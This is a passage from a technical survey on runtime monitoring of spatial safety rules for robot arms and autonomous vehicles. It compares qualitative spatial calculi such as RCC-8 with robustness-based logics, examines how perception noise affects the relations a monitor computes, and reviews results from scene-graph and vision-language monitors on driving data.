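Recalculating the radius at every step avoids this waste. Composition still works at each moment, but reasoning across moments becomes harder because the arm can now enter the zone just by speeding up. The fast procedure of Cohen-Solal and colleagues for sequences of observations requires every region to keep a constant size, but this zone's size changes. If the radius jumps between preset values, the arm can also pass from DC to PO without touching the edge. A program that enforces continuity would reject that correct observation as impossible.

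A better compromise is a set of nested zones with fixed radii, say 0.48, 0.70 and 1.22 m, and a rule for each range of speeds:

always (if the arm is faster than 0.5 m/s, then R {DC, EC} Z₃)

Using three zones instead of one increases the kitchen network from three regions to five and the first pass of algebraic closure from 3 checks to 30, which is still trivial. The drawback is excess caution, because an arm moving at 0.3 m/s needs a distance of 0.52 m but has to keep the 0.70 m required for the next speed limit. More zones would narrow that gap. The speed test is also still a numerical condition that must be evaluated outside RCC-8.

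*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells that work with two such zones. A laser scanner watches an inner protective field, where the arm must stand still, and an outer warning field. Between their boundaries, d₀ and d₁, the arm's speed rises in a straight line from zero to its normal value:

s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

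RCC-8 can describe both ends of this rule but not the slope between them. To follow the slope, the controller needs the distance itself. If the person is 0.9 m away, solving the S_p formula for speed gives a limit of 0.70 m/s, whereas the nested zones would hold the arm to 0.5 m/s.

Even the full formula can be too cautious. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that the usual assumption of constant human speed makes robots halt unnecessarily. Their safety filter uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm will come while the arm brakes. A zone that reproduced this calculation would also have to change with acceleration, and the zone's geometry, rather than the calculus, would then express nearly all of the constraint.

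### One centimetre or one metre

RCC-8 describes both clearances as DC, but STL gives them different robustness values. *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for calculating robustness. For a condition such as "the distance is at least b", robustness is the distance minus b. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "Not" reverses the sign.

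For the separation rule, the robustness of a run is therefore

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − S_p(v(t)))

where d(t) is the distance between arm and person. In the following run, the arm slows down as the person approaches.

| Step | Distance (m) | Arm speed (m/s) | Required (m) | Margin (m) | Relation to speed-dependent zone | Margin to fixed 1.22 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.22 | +0.38 | DC | +0.38 |
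| 2 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.22 | +0.08 | DC | +0.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.30 | DC | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.01 | DC | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.48 | +0.12 | DC | −0.62 |

The run satisfies the speed-dependent rule with robustness +0.01 and violates the fixed rule with robustness −0.62. An RCC-8 monitor with the speed-dependent zone outputs DC five times, which does not show that step 4 was nearly a violation.

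Robustness measures the margin in metres even when the rule is about time. If a knife must leave the zone within two seconds, a knife that gets 20 cm clear after 1.9 seconds scores the same as one that gets 20 cm clear immediately. When a rule joins a distance and a force with "and", robustness is the smaller of a number of metres and a number of newtons, which means little until someone chooses a common scale.

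The margin also depends on what the monitor measures. Luo and colleagues illustrate "close to" with the distance between the centres of two objects. Suppose a knife is 30 cm long, the hand has a radius of 6 cm, and their centres must stay at least 20 cm apart. At 21 cm the robustness is +1 cm, but if the knife points at the hand, its tip is touching the skin.

### Logics with both relations and numbers

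Several logics put spatial relations and measured quantities into the same formula. They differ mainly in the objects they describe.

| Logic | Objects | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaTiaL | convex shapes with orientations | always not (knife closeTo₀.₇ hand) | the knife is never within 0.7 m of the hand |
| GSTL | nodes in a layered graph of things and their parts | cut until^before_[2,5] reach | the cut ends at 2 seconds and the reach begins at 5 |
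| STREL | places in a graph with distances on its edges | always (if person, then escape_≥2m clear) | a person always has a clear route to a place 2 m away |
| SpaTeL | an image divided into quarters, and those into quarters again | always (north-east quarter: occupancy ≤ 0.3) | objects never fill more than 30% of that quarter |

*SpaTiaL* (Pek, Schuppe and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to the kitchen scene. It builds its relations on signed distance, which is positive when two shapes are apart, zero when they touch, and negative by their depth of overlap when they intersect. The shapes must be convex, so a mug has to be represented as several pieces. Projections onto an axis define "left of" and "above", and every relation has a robustness value. One formula can therefore require the knife to stay left of the hand, half a metre away and not pointing at it.

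However, the relations do not form a calculus, and some of their names are misleading. Pek and colleagues define "right of" as "not entirely left of", so a blade directly over the hand satisfies "the blade is right of the hand". An engineer who wants the blade entirely to the right has to write "the hand is left of the blade" instead. When two objects touch, their signed distance is exactly zero, and both "overlaps" and "does not overlap" are satisfied, whereas RCC-8 has a separate relation for contact, EC.

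The time needed to monitor a SpaTiaL formula grows with the number of its parts and the length of the recorded history, and exponentially with the depth of nesting. Pek and colleagues reduce the work by storing earlier results and checking only a recent window of the history. In their tests on a laptop-class processor, monitoring a block-pushing rule on video at 30 frames a second took 32 milliseconds per frame, just under the 33 available. A pick-and-place rule took 71 milliseconds, more than twice the limit. At 10 frames a second, the pick-and-place rule took 16 milliseconds, well within the 100 available.

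Pek and colleagues' worst-case margin also hid progress. When a person pushed one of two red blocks towards its goal, the overall value did not change, because the other red block was still further away. They therefore also report a value for each part of a formula.

They prove no decidability result. For planning, they replace every relation with an independent proposition and build an automaton from the temporal part. The automaton can contain steps that require an object to be both near another object and far from it. Their planner discards such a step only after failing to find a position that satisfies it. A composition table would exclude many contradictions in advance.

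GSTL has a complexity result. Liu, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *A graph-based spatial temporal logic for knowledge representation and automated reasoning*, connect each object to its parts and near neighbours. They describe the direction between neighbours with one Allen relation on each of three axes, which gives 13³ = 2,197 base relations. These cover all eight RCC-8 relations if every object is a box aligned with the axes. That assumption fits knives poorly, because the box around a 30 by 3 cm blade lying diagonally has about six times the blade's area.

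The logic also attaches Allen relations to "until" and gives them times, so "before" can include the length of the gap. These additions make the formula shorter. Liu and colleagues claim that ordinary STL cannot express such relations, but their translation writes "overlaps" as a list of plain conditions at particular time steps, which STL can also state.

Liu and colleagues prove that satisfiability is NP-complete by replacing each spatial statement with a new Boolean variable and passing the result to a SAT solver. As in Roşu and Bensalem's monitor, the solver can then accept contradictory relations, such as "the knife is left of the hand" and "the hand is left of the knife". A consistency check at each time step would catch these contradictions. It would be fast because Liu and colleagues allow only convex relations, for which such checks take polynomial time. The proof also copies a condition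 for every time step in its window, so a condition as short as "always for the next million steps" produces a million copies.

Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (STREL) describes routes. Its "reach" operator requires a path of limited length through places that satisfy one condition to a place that satisfies another. Its "escape" operator requires a way out, which suits a hazard that the ISO standard lists separately, people becoming trapped inside a robot's safeguarded space. RCC-8 can't express this requirement, because an RCC-8 region may consist of separate pieces, and a free area in two pieces offers no route from one to the other. A monitor can check "reach" with an upper limit on distance by running a shortest-path search at each time step, which takes polynomial time in the size of the graph.

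SpaTeL is better suited to patterns across a whole scene, such as crowding, than to relations between two named objects. Its formulas move from an image to its quarters, then to smaller squares. Dividing a square work area 2.56 m wide down to one-centimetre cells gives a tree of 87,381 squares, and a monitor may have to update all of them for each frame. Liu and colleagues say GSTL is more expressive than STREL and SpaTeL because it represents parts as well as neighbours. But GSTL has no single operator for a route of arbitrary length, so STREL is the better choice for the trapped-person case.

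### Why use coarse relations at all?

People state many safety rules without numbers, such as "keep the knife off the cloth", "don't reach across me" and "wait until I have finished". Pek and colleagues consider logics with discrete statements more user-friendly than those over continuous signals, so they chose relations close to everyday language. They tested monitoring and planning, but not whether people make fewer mistakes when they write rules this way.

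There is better evidence that relations still apply when the scene changes. In the block-pushing test, the red and green blocks had to pass between two blue ones. Halfway through, the person moved the blue blocks. The rule referred to the blocks, not their coordinates, so it applied to the new gap unchanged. Pek and colleagues used the same language for a simulated arm, a pair of real ABB arms and pedestrians filmed by a drone. A planner controlled the arms, so the tests show that the rules transfer between machines but not that a neural policy would obey them.

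The numerical thresholds carried over less well. For the pedestrians, Pek and colleagues chose a minimum gap of 15 pixels by trial, and a camera at another height would need a different value. One rule required people who came too close to stay apart between one and two seconds later. Of 66 objects, 31 broke this rule when "too close" meant overlapping outlines, and 41 broke it when "too close" meant a gap of 15 pixels or less.

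This favours keeping the relation in the rule and calculating the number separately, as the factory cells with laser scanners already do. If the kitchen gets a heavier arm that brakes half as hard, the rule "the arm stays out of the person's zone" stays the same, and only the radius changes, to 2.06 m at full speed. But someone has to recalculate it. With the old radius of 1.22 m, the monitor would still output DC when the arm was 1.3 m from the person, which is 76 cm inside the new radius.

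## How can qualitative relations be computed from noisy sensor data?

On most robots, grounding happens in three stages. A camera records colour and depth, a detector or tracker turns each image into object positions and outlines, and a final program compares the outlines and outputs a relation. *QSRlib* (Gatsoulis, Alomari and colleagues) describes an open-source library for the last stage, which accepts points or boxes from any tracker and returns RCC relations, cardinal directions, QTC relations or pairs of Allen relations, one for each image axis. In deployment tests on robots, the library worked with a vision system running at more than 20 frames a second, so speed is not the obstacle. Most errors enter before the last stage, which only compares numbers.

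### Where errors enter

*Automated noninvasive epithelial cell counting in phase contrast microscopy images* checks the regions found in microscope images against known cell positions and distinguishes four kinds of error: merged, split, undetected and spurious regions. A robot's detector can make all four in a kitchen. If it merges the blade with the hand beside it, there are no longer two regions to compare. It can also mistake a reflection in a steel pan for another knife, which makes the robot stop unnecessarily.

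An undetected hand is more dangerous. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard LTL monitors treat the absence of a proposition as its negation. In their example, a simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste for cuts. If the camera misses a cut on the first barrel and the rover drives on to the second, the monitor treats this as correctly leaving an undamaged barrel. Ferrando and Malvone split each proposition into two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If the detector finds no hand, "G overlaps H" is neither known to be true nor known to be false, so the monitor can treat the relation as missing.

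A partly hidden hand causes a different error. If two fingers are hidden, the detector outlines only the visible part of the hand, and the last program compares the blade with that incomplete outline. It may then output DC, without marking the relation as uncertain, while the blade is touching one of the hidden fingers.

Box-shaped approximations add errors even when detection is perfect. QSRlib computes RCC relations between flat rectangles rather than true outlines. If each box contains its whole object, objects with disconnected boxes are also disconnected. But boxes can overlap when the objects don't touch, because the hand may be in an empty corner of the knife's box or, under an overhead camera, 40 cm below the knife. For keep-out rules, boxes that contain their whole objects therefore cause false alarms but no missed contacts. For a stay-inside rule, the engineer has to draw the container's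 box inside the true boundary of the work area, because the knife could leave the area without leaving a larger box.

The guarantee for keep-out rules also fails if a box is too small. A detector trained to place edges correctly on average will cut off part of the object in many frames, so the boxes need padding.

### Why contact relations are fragile

EC holds only if the gap between two regions is exactly zero. Suppose a hand rests against the knife handle and the measured gap has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm. About half the measurements will be positive, giving DC, and half negative, giving PO. None will be exactly zero, because any single value of a continuous distribution has probability zero. With independent noise at 10 frames a second, the output switches between DC and PO about five times a second and is never EC, the true relation. If a camera measures in whole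 pixels, two edges sometimes have the same coordinate, but how often this happens depends on the pixel size.

Four of the eight RCC-8 relations (EC, TPP, TPPi and EQ) depend on boundaries that coincide, as do seven of the thirteen relations in Allen's algebra ("meets", "starts", "finishes", their converses, and "equals").

Many vision systems therefore drop these distinctions. For computer vision, Gatsoulis and colleagues often find RCC-8 less useful than RCC-5, which merges DC with EC, TPP with NTPP, and TPPi with NTPPi. *Grounding Dynamic Spatial Relations for Embodied (Robot) Interaction* (2016) also uses RCC-5, computed from thresholds on position and size. It treats "meets", "starts" and "finishes" as irrelevant for visual perception because they happen in an instant.

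The rule "always (R {DC, EC} Z)" can still be written in RCC-5, where {DC, EC} is a single relation. But "always (G DC H)" can't, because RCC-5 doesn't distinguish touching from not touching. An engineer who wants to forbid contact has to define a zone that extends a few centimetres around the hand and require the knife to stay out of it. This is usually better, because the rule no longer depends on detecting the exact point of contact, which the camera can't measure.

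### Tolerance bands and hysteresis

The simplest way to keep EC is to let it cover a range of gaps. QSRlib has a "quantisation factor" that sets how far apart two regions must be before they count as disconnected. With a symmetric tolerance of 1 cm, a gap above 1 cm is DC, a gap between −1 cm and 1 cm is EC, and anything lower is an overlap. In the resting-hand example, 95% of frames would give EC.

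The width of the band affects what the safety rule permits. If the rule permits touching, a blade 8 mm inside the hand still counts as "touching". A safety monitor should therefore extend the band only outwards, so that any negative gap counts as an overlap. The name of a relation is not a reliable guide to the distances it covers. In an example of distance labels from Gatsoulis and colleagues, "touch" applies to anything closer than half a metre.

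A symmetric band also makes the composition table invalid. Suppose the blade is 8 mm inside the zone, which counts as EC, and the nearest part of the hand is 15 mm inside it, which counts as NTPP. The gap between blade and hand is 7 mm, which also counts as EC. Under the composition table, however, a blade that touches the zone from outside must be disconnected from a hand that is inside the zone and doesn't touch its edge. Algebraic closure therefore produces an empty entry, even though every measurement was exact.

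A monitor can instead pass the uncertainty on. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that represents each measurement as an interval and returns "unknown" whenever the threshold lies inside it. The paper proves that a rule is satisfied if the whole interval of possible margins is positive. Its case study concerns air-quality stations in Lombardy, but the method works equally well for a knife, where a measured gap of 0.5 cm, give or take 1 cm, becomes the set of possible relations {DC, EC, PO}. Composition stays correct as long as the true relation is in the set.

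That condition depends on the error bound. If the noise is Gaussian and the interval extends three standard deviations each way, 0.27% of measurements fall outside it, or about 97 frames an hour at 10 frames a second. Conformal methods can compute such bounds from recorded data.

With bands, the relation still flickers when the gap is near a band's edge. Hysteresis removes most of this flicker by using two thresholds. The monitor might change from DC to EC when the gap falls below 1 cm, but change back only when the gap exceeds 2 cm. Noise of a few millimetres cannot cross both thresholds. The alarm starts as promptly as before but stops later. However, the relation now depends on history. At a gap of 1.5 cm, the monitor labels an approaching knife DC and a retreating one EC, so composition can again produce contradictions that are not in the scene.

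### Smoothing over several frames

Sridhar, Cohn and Hogg (2011), in *From Video to RCC8*, combine distance with a model of how relations change. They show that distances between regions x, y and their Boolean combinations can distinguish all eight RCC-8 relations. They merge these distances into one measure that rises or falls steadily along certain paths through the conceptual neighbours, for example as one region expands. The measure therefore indicates both which relation a pair of regions is in and how close the pair is to its next relation.

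A hidden Markov model uses this measure to remove jitter. It treats the true relation as a hidden state and the measured distances as noisy evidence of that state, and it assigns a probability to each change of state. For related software, *REDVINE Version 0.5 Beta Documentation* (Sridhar, Gu and colleagues) attributes the jitter to unstable bounding boxes and takes the probabilities of change from hand-annotated video.

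Suppose the smoothing model has only two states, "apart" and "overlapping", with a 1% chance of changing at each frame, and each suspicious frame favours "overlapping" by 10 to 1. Interpreting a single suspicious frame as a real overlap requires two changes, one in and one out, which is about 9,800 times less likely than no change. Evidence of 10 to 1 is too weak to outweigh that, so the output stays "apart". While the suspicious frames continue, an overlap requires only one change, at odds of 99 to 1 against, and two frames are enough to outweigh that.

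This is useful for recognising activities in video, which was the purpose of the work, but it has a serious drawback in a safety monitor. People rarely get cut in the training videos, so the learned probability of a blade entering a hand will be tiny. If it is one in 10,000, the same model needs four frames of evidence instead of two, which makes the smoothing slowest to register the most important event.

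### False alarms and stopping distance

Smoothing over several frames can reduce a monitor's false alarms. At 10 frames a second, there are 36,000 frames in an hour. If 1% of them wrongly show an overlap and each triggers an alarm, the monitor raises about 360 false alarms an hour, which is too many for practical use. If the monitor instead requires an overlap in three consecutive frames, and errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01³, or one in a million per frame. That gives about one false alarm every 28 hours.

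The third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers 20 cm in that time, and the person moves too. In the separation example, each extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm, so the required distance grows from 1.22 m to 1.74 m.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent from frame to frame, but a reflection or a badly fitted box usually lasts for many frames. If 1% of frames are still wrong, but each wrong frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 360 wrong frames an hour come in about 36 episodes averaging ten frames each.

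| Consecutive frames required | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, persistent errors | Added delay | Arm travel at 1 m/s | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 36 | 0 s | 0 cm | 1.22 m |
| 2 | 3.6 | 32 | 0.1 s | 10 cm | 1.48 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 29 | 0.2 s | 20 cm | 1.74 m |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 24 | 0.4 s | 40 cm | 2.26 m |

When errors persist across frames, the three-frame rule removes only a fifth of the false alarms, leaving about 800 times as many as predicted by the calculation that assumes independent errors. A faster camera shortens the delay but makes neighbouring frames more alike, so their errors are even less independent. Adding a second sensor that fails for different reasons is more effective than using a faster camera.

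The rule also misses real intrusions shorter than 0.2 seconds, because they can't appear in three frames at this rate. One compromise is to slow the arm at the first suspicious frame and stop it at the third, which limits how far it moves while the monitor waits.

### Fuzzy and probabilistic relations

A program can give each relation a degree instead of choosing one. *Fuzzy region connection calculus* (Schockaert, De Cock and colleagues, 2008) interprets connection as closeness. For instance, the degree of connection could be 1 at contact and fall steadily to 0 at 10 cm, which gives 0.7 for a knife 3 cm from the hand. The degree keeps some of the distance information that DC discards, and it changes smoothly as the knife moves.

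A degree of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of contact, since the knife in this example is certainly not touching the hand. If the camera data are consistent with a gap of either zero or 6 cm, that uncertainty should be expressed as a probability, because averaging the two cases into a degree of 0.7 would hide the possibility of contact.

*Probabilistic Region Connection Calculus*, by Girlea and Amir, gives RCC a probabilistic semantics. Ten regions form 45 pairs, so the eight base relations of RCC-8 can be combined in 8⁴⁵, or about 4 × 10⁴⁰, ways, each of which could need its own probability. To handle distributions this large, Girlea and Amir use Markov random fields, which represent a distribution as a product of factors that each involve only a few variables. In RCC-8, one factor per triple of regions could give probability zero to every combination that the composition table forbids.

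QSRlib offers a simpler version for distances alone, the Probabilistic Qualitative Distance Calculus, which models labels such as "near" and "far" as overlapping Gaussian curves instead of ranges with sharp limits. The engineer still chooses the curves, so the output reflects how people use the words rather than how often the sensor is wrong.

### The Probabilistic Allen Algebra

For intervals, Eggert (2026), in *PAA*, derives the probabilities from the measurements themselves. The method gives each interval an uncertain midpoint t and an uncertain duration d, both Gaussian, with the duration cut off below zero. The ends are then t − d/2 and t + d/2. The probability that relation R holds between X and Y is

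P(X R Y) = ∫ 1[X R Y] p(X, Y) dX dY

where p is the joint density of the two intervals, and 1[X R Y] equals 1 if the relation holds for a definite pair and 0 otherwise. In other words, if a program drew many definite pairs from the distribution, P would be the fraction for which R holds.

Each Allen relation corresponds to a few inequalities between the endpoints of two intervals. To give contact relations a positive probability, Eggert uses one tolerance, τ. Two endpoints coincide if they differ by at most τ, and one precedes the other if they differ by more. Because both tests use the same τ, every pair of intervals satisfies exactly one of the thirteen relations, and the relations' probabilities sum to 1. With separate tolerances, some pairs would satisfy either no relation or two relations.

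In Eggert's worked example, a storm lasts from roughly hour 0 to hour 4 and a power cut from roughly hour 1.5 to hour 4.5. The midpoints and durations have standard deviations of 0.5 or 0.6 hours, and τ is 0.4 hours. The probability is 0.52 that the storm overlaps the power cut, 0.27 that it is "finished by" the power cut (both end together), and 0.10 that it contains the power cut. A program that kept only the most likely relation would report "overlaps" and be wrong almost half the time. Nearly all the uncertainty is about which ended first, so an engineer would know which measurement to improve.

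The contact formula is short enough to apply to the kitchen. Suppose the best estimate is that a reach begins Δ = 60 milliseconds after a cut ends, each time has a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and τ is 100 milliseconds. The difference has standard deviation σ = √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71 milliseconds. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

P(contact) = Φ((τ − Δ)/σ) − Φ((−τ − Δ)/σ) ≈ 0.71 − 0.01 = 0.70

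If both actions last much longer than τ, this is the probability of "meets". "Before" gets 0.29 and "overlaps" gets 0.01.

A monitor for mutual exclusion should compute the probability of any overlap directly, with τ = 0, because the rule doesn't need a contact relation. The probability that the reach begins before the cut ends is Φ(−60/71), or about 0.20. If the monitor used the relation probabilities above, it would put the probability that the rule holds at 0.99, because the rule allows "before" and "meets" and the tolerance counts overlaps of up to 100 milliseconds as "meets".

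Eggert also warns against picking the most probable of the thirteen relations. Contact relations occupy thin bands, so they tend to be less probable than their neighbours, and as τ shrinks they can never be the most probable. Choosing first between broad families such as "before" and "overlapping" is more stable. For safety, adding up the probabilities of all forbidden relations and comparing the sum with a limit is simpler still.

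The published checks show that the probabilities sum to 1 and agree with random sampling to about 0.0002. They test the mathematics, but not whether a camera's errors are Gaussian. Small errors in a boundary's position may be Gaussian, but a Gaussian model of those errors doesn't cover a hand that goes undetected. Eggert describes the natural next step as extending the method to rectangles by treating each axis as an interval. This would give probabilities for RCC-8 relations between boxes, but it would still have the limits of representing objects as boxes.

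### Contradictions as evidence of error

Algebraic closure can also detect errors, because contradictory reports can't all be right. Researchers in other fields already use this idea. *Automated segmentation of complex patterns in biological tissues* describes software that draws a graph of which tiles in stingray cartilage touch each other. The tiles form a very regular network, so a human proofreader can check irregularities as possible errors. A kitchen has no such regularity, so the monitor has to rely on composition and known facts.

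The check can't detect errors if all the relations are computed exactly from one set of boxes, because the boxes satisfy those relations however wrong they are. Gatsoulis and colleagues similarly note that data from a single source is likely to be consistent. To find errors, a monitor needs a second sensor or an independently known fact, such as H NTPP Z.

Even then, the check finds only some errors. In the table, one sensor reports the knife's relation to the zone, and another reports the knife's relation to the hand.

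| True situation | Reports | Contradiction with H NTPP Z |
|---|---|---|
| knife clear of zone and hand | G DC Z, G PO H | yes |
| knife in the zone, cutting the hand | G DC Z, G PO H | yes |
| knife in the zone, cutting the hand | G PO Z, G DC H | no |
| knife in the zone, cutting the hand | G DC Z, G DC H | no |

The first two rows contain the same reports, although one situation is harmless and the other is an injury. A contradiction therefore doesn't show which sensor is faulty, and the monitor can't safely dismiss the alarming report. In the last two rows, the sensor misses the cut and nothing contradicts it. Other errors that produce no contradiction include an undetected hand, a knife that the detector labels as a spoon, and a calibration error that shifts every object by the same 5 cm.

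A monitor can also check for sensor errors by looking at jumps between frames. QSRlib can detect when a pair of objects skips a relation that continuous motion would require, and a program can then insert the missing relation or discard the observation. But an arm moving at 1 m/s covers 10 cm between frames at 10 frames a second, so a direct change from DC to PO is ordinary. A monitor that discarded it would throw away the first frame of a real collision. Calculating the speed a jump would require is a better way to distinguish sensor errors from real motion. If the knife appears 40 cm from its last position after a tenth of a second, it would have had to move at 4 m/s, which the engineer can compare with the arm's maximum speed.

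### What happens to the complexity guarantees

Uncertainty about a boundary typically produces a set of possible relations, such as {DC, EC, PO} for a knife near the edge of a zone or {PO, TPP, NTPP} for a knife almost inside it. Both sets belong to the tractable subset Ĥ₈, so algebraic closure still decides consistency.

Schockaert, De Cock and Kerre (2009), in *Spatial reasoning in a fuzzy region connection calculus*, turn satisfiability and entailment into linear programming problems and prove that reasoning with fuzzy degrees is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary RCC-8. A single linear programme can be solved in time polynomial in its size, so unless P = NP, the general problem must require very many programmes or very large ones.

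Probabilities cause more trouble, because they can reintroduce the hard either-or relations even when a program uses only base relations. In the ring of five regions where closure misses a contradiction, suppose a perception network gives each neighbouring pair a 50% probability of NTPP and 50% of NTPPi, and gives every other pair a 100% probability of partial overlap. These probabilities are possible for any three of the regions, so a check on triples will not find a problem. But no arrangement of all five regions satisfies these relations, so no joint distribution can have these probabilities. The proof that closure is sufficient for Ĥ₈ does not cover this case.

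If a program derives every relation from one joint distribution over positions, as Eggert does for intervals, the results are always compatible with each other. The program can draw random positions, compute the ordinary relations for each draw, and count how often each relation holds. The work grows only with the number of draws and pairs. Rare events require many draws, though, since a one-in-a-million contact will usually not appear in 100,000.

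When only separate probabilities are available, a monitor can make inferences with little computation by adding the chances of error. If G DC Z and H NTPP Z are each 99% certain, then G DC H is at least 98% certain, however the two errors are related. With ten such facts, this lower bound falls to 90%.

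## How have monitors performed when their inputs come from learned perception?

Monitors that check spatial rules have caught neural driving systems breaking traffic rules many times, but in most of those tests the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. When a neural network supplied the spatial relations, the results ranged from fairly good to nearly useless. Most of this evidence comes from driving, and only a little from robot arms.

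### Scene graphs from a simulator

A scene graph has a node for each object and a labelled edge for each relation between two objects, such as "car 1 is in lane 2". Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, wrote a query language for such graphs, the Scene Graph Language. A query starts from a set of nodes and follows every edge with a given label, for example from the monitored car along "near collision", which means within 4 metres. Comparing the size of the resulting set with a number gives a true-or-false proposition, and LTL formulas combine these propositions. The stop-sign rule reads:

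always (if not hasStop and next hasStop, then next (hasStop until (isStopped or always hasStop)))

Here, hasStop is true while a stop sign controls the car's lane. The car must therefore stop before it passes the sign, unless the run ends first.

The team tested InterFuser, TCP and LAV, three leading driving systems built around neural networks, on ten routes each in the CARLA simulator. Fifteen monitors covered nine rules from Virginia's driving code, and violations occurred in 188 of the 450 combinations of system, route and monitor. The cars entered the opposing lane on 15 of the 30 runs and broke the stop-sign rule on 22.

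Some of the alarms were doubtful even though the scene graphs were exact. The rule against stopping without a reason raised an alarm on 17 runs. Nine of those stops had no justification, but in four the car was waiting behind a vehicle more than 7 metres ahead, and in the other four a traffic light was just changing from red. The way the rule was written caused these last eight alarms. Another rule forbids steering right in the rightmost lane outside junctions, and the car broke it in all 30 runs. Many of those violations were probably harmless, because a car has to steer right to follow a right-hand bend.

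The language also has no way to refer to the same vehicle at two different times. If a car is too close to a van, changes lane and is then too close to another car, a rule against following too closely for two steps raises a false alarm. In *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025), Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues fixed this with variables that stand for one object throughout a run:

always not (tooCloseTo(e) and next tooCloseTo(e))

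The new language, SceneFlow, checks the formula separately for each vehicle that e could stand for. It can express 110 of the 114 sections of the Virginia code that apply to autonomous vehicles, compared with 87 for the older language. The four it cannot express, such as the ban on reckless driving, are too vague to formalise.

One right-of-way rule requires a vehicle that arrives at a stop sign to wait until any vehicle already at the intersection has left. In 30 runs, the same three driving systems broke this rule 34 times, and the simulated traffic around them broke it 69 times. The graphs again came from the simulator. In a separate recorded scenario, the monitor reported three failures to yield by drivers who had stopped several metres short of the line, because its definition of "at the intersection" did not count them as having arrived.

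SceneFlow keeps objects in the graph after they leave view, and the engineer chooses which of their relations persist. The road layout can persist, but the colour of a traffic light can't. This avoids the stale readings that DyKnow can produce because it reuses the latest value by default.

Checking the rules takes longer when there is more traffic. When all the rules ran in parallel, 99.63% of frames took less than half a second, but the slowest took 13.46 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 190 metres. These times don't include building the graph, which took 288 milliseconds per frame in the earlier study.

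*Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) replaces the text query with a small graph. An engineer draws the required situation and attaches numerical conditions to it. In one example, a car that changes lane to pass an obstacle must stay at least 5 metres from the obstacle and 30 metres from the oncoming vehicle. The monitor searches the current scene graph for a part that matches the drawing, then checks the numerical conditions. The paper is a research preview that does not test a driving system or report any violations.

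Finding such a match is NP-complete, as is checking consistency in RCC-8, but here the difficulty grows with the size of the drawing. For any fixed drawing, the search takes polynomial time. Missing and multiple matches are a more serious problem. The published algorithm returns "false" if it finds no match, so a rule drawn with an oncoming vehicle counts as violated on an empty road. It also assumes at most one match, so with two oncoming cars it could check the distant one and ignore the near one.

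Another line of work uses MS, a logic of metric spaces, to specify and monitor spatial rules for autonomous vehicles. In 2024, researchers used it as the basis for runtime verification of three traffic rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Saxena and colleagues object that logics of this type express facts such as "the car is in this lane" only indirectly, through geometry, and lack a suitable way to represent curved roads.

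### Scene graphs from real images

Researchers used simulator graphs because the available programs for building graphs from sensor data were inaccurate or left out lanes and traffic signals, as Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues explain in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*.

The most direct test of learned relations uses vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues asked such models where vehicles, people and bicycles were relative to the camera car. The six possible relations were left of, in front of, right of, within 25 metres, 25 to 40 metres away, and 40 to 60 metres away. Under one rule, if a vehicle is within 25 metres for two consecutive steps while the car is driving at 25 mph or more, the car must be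 braking at the second step.

Standard models did poorly, but fine-tuning on labelled driving images raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.93. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect. On 199 recorded Waymo sequences with more than 39,000 frames, monitors using the fine-tuned model found 27 of the 34 violations that appeared in the exact data and raised four false alarms.

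A fifth of violations is too many for a sole safeguard to miss, and the test conditions were favourable. The fine-tuning images came partly from Waymo, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work with an unfamiliar camera. The dataset's labels also leave out any object hidden behind another, so failing to detect a cyclist hidden behind a van doesn't count as an error.

In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) used SceneFlow's checker to search 850 real driving recordings for particular events. This was an offline search, not safety monitoring, but the checker's input contained the same perception errors as a monitor's would. The table gives F1 scores for finding each event and the vehicle involved.

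| Information in the graph | Following within 30 m | Cutting in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| camera images with object tracking | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| plus recorded positions and speeds | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| plus a detailed road map | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| the same, ignoring which vehicle it was | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With camera images alone, the program reported a following event in 92% of the recordings that contained none. It estimated positions by projecting the image onto the ground, which gives wrong positions whenever the car pitches on an uneven road. The scores in the lower rows are inflated because Ramdhan and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same recorded positions and map.

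Many of the remaining errors came from tracking. If the tracker gives a vehicle a new identity halfway through an event, the checker treats it as two vehicles and may miss the event. For example, if e changes identity between two frames, the rule against following too closely raises no alarm. SceneFlow's variables therefore remove one type of false alarm but cause new missed violations.

### Conformal calibration

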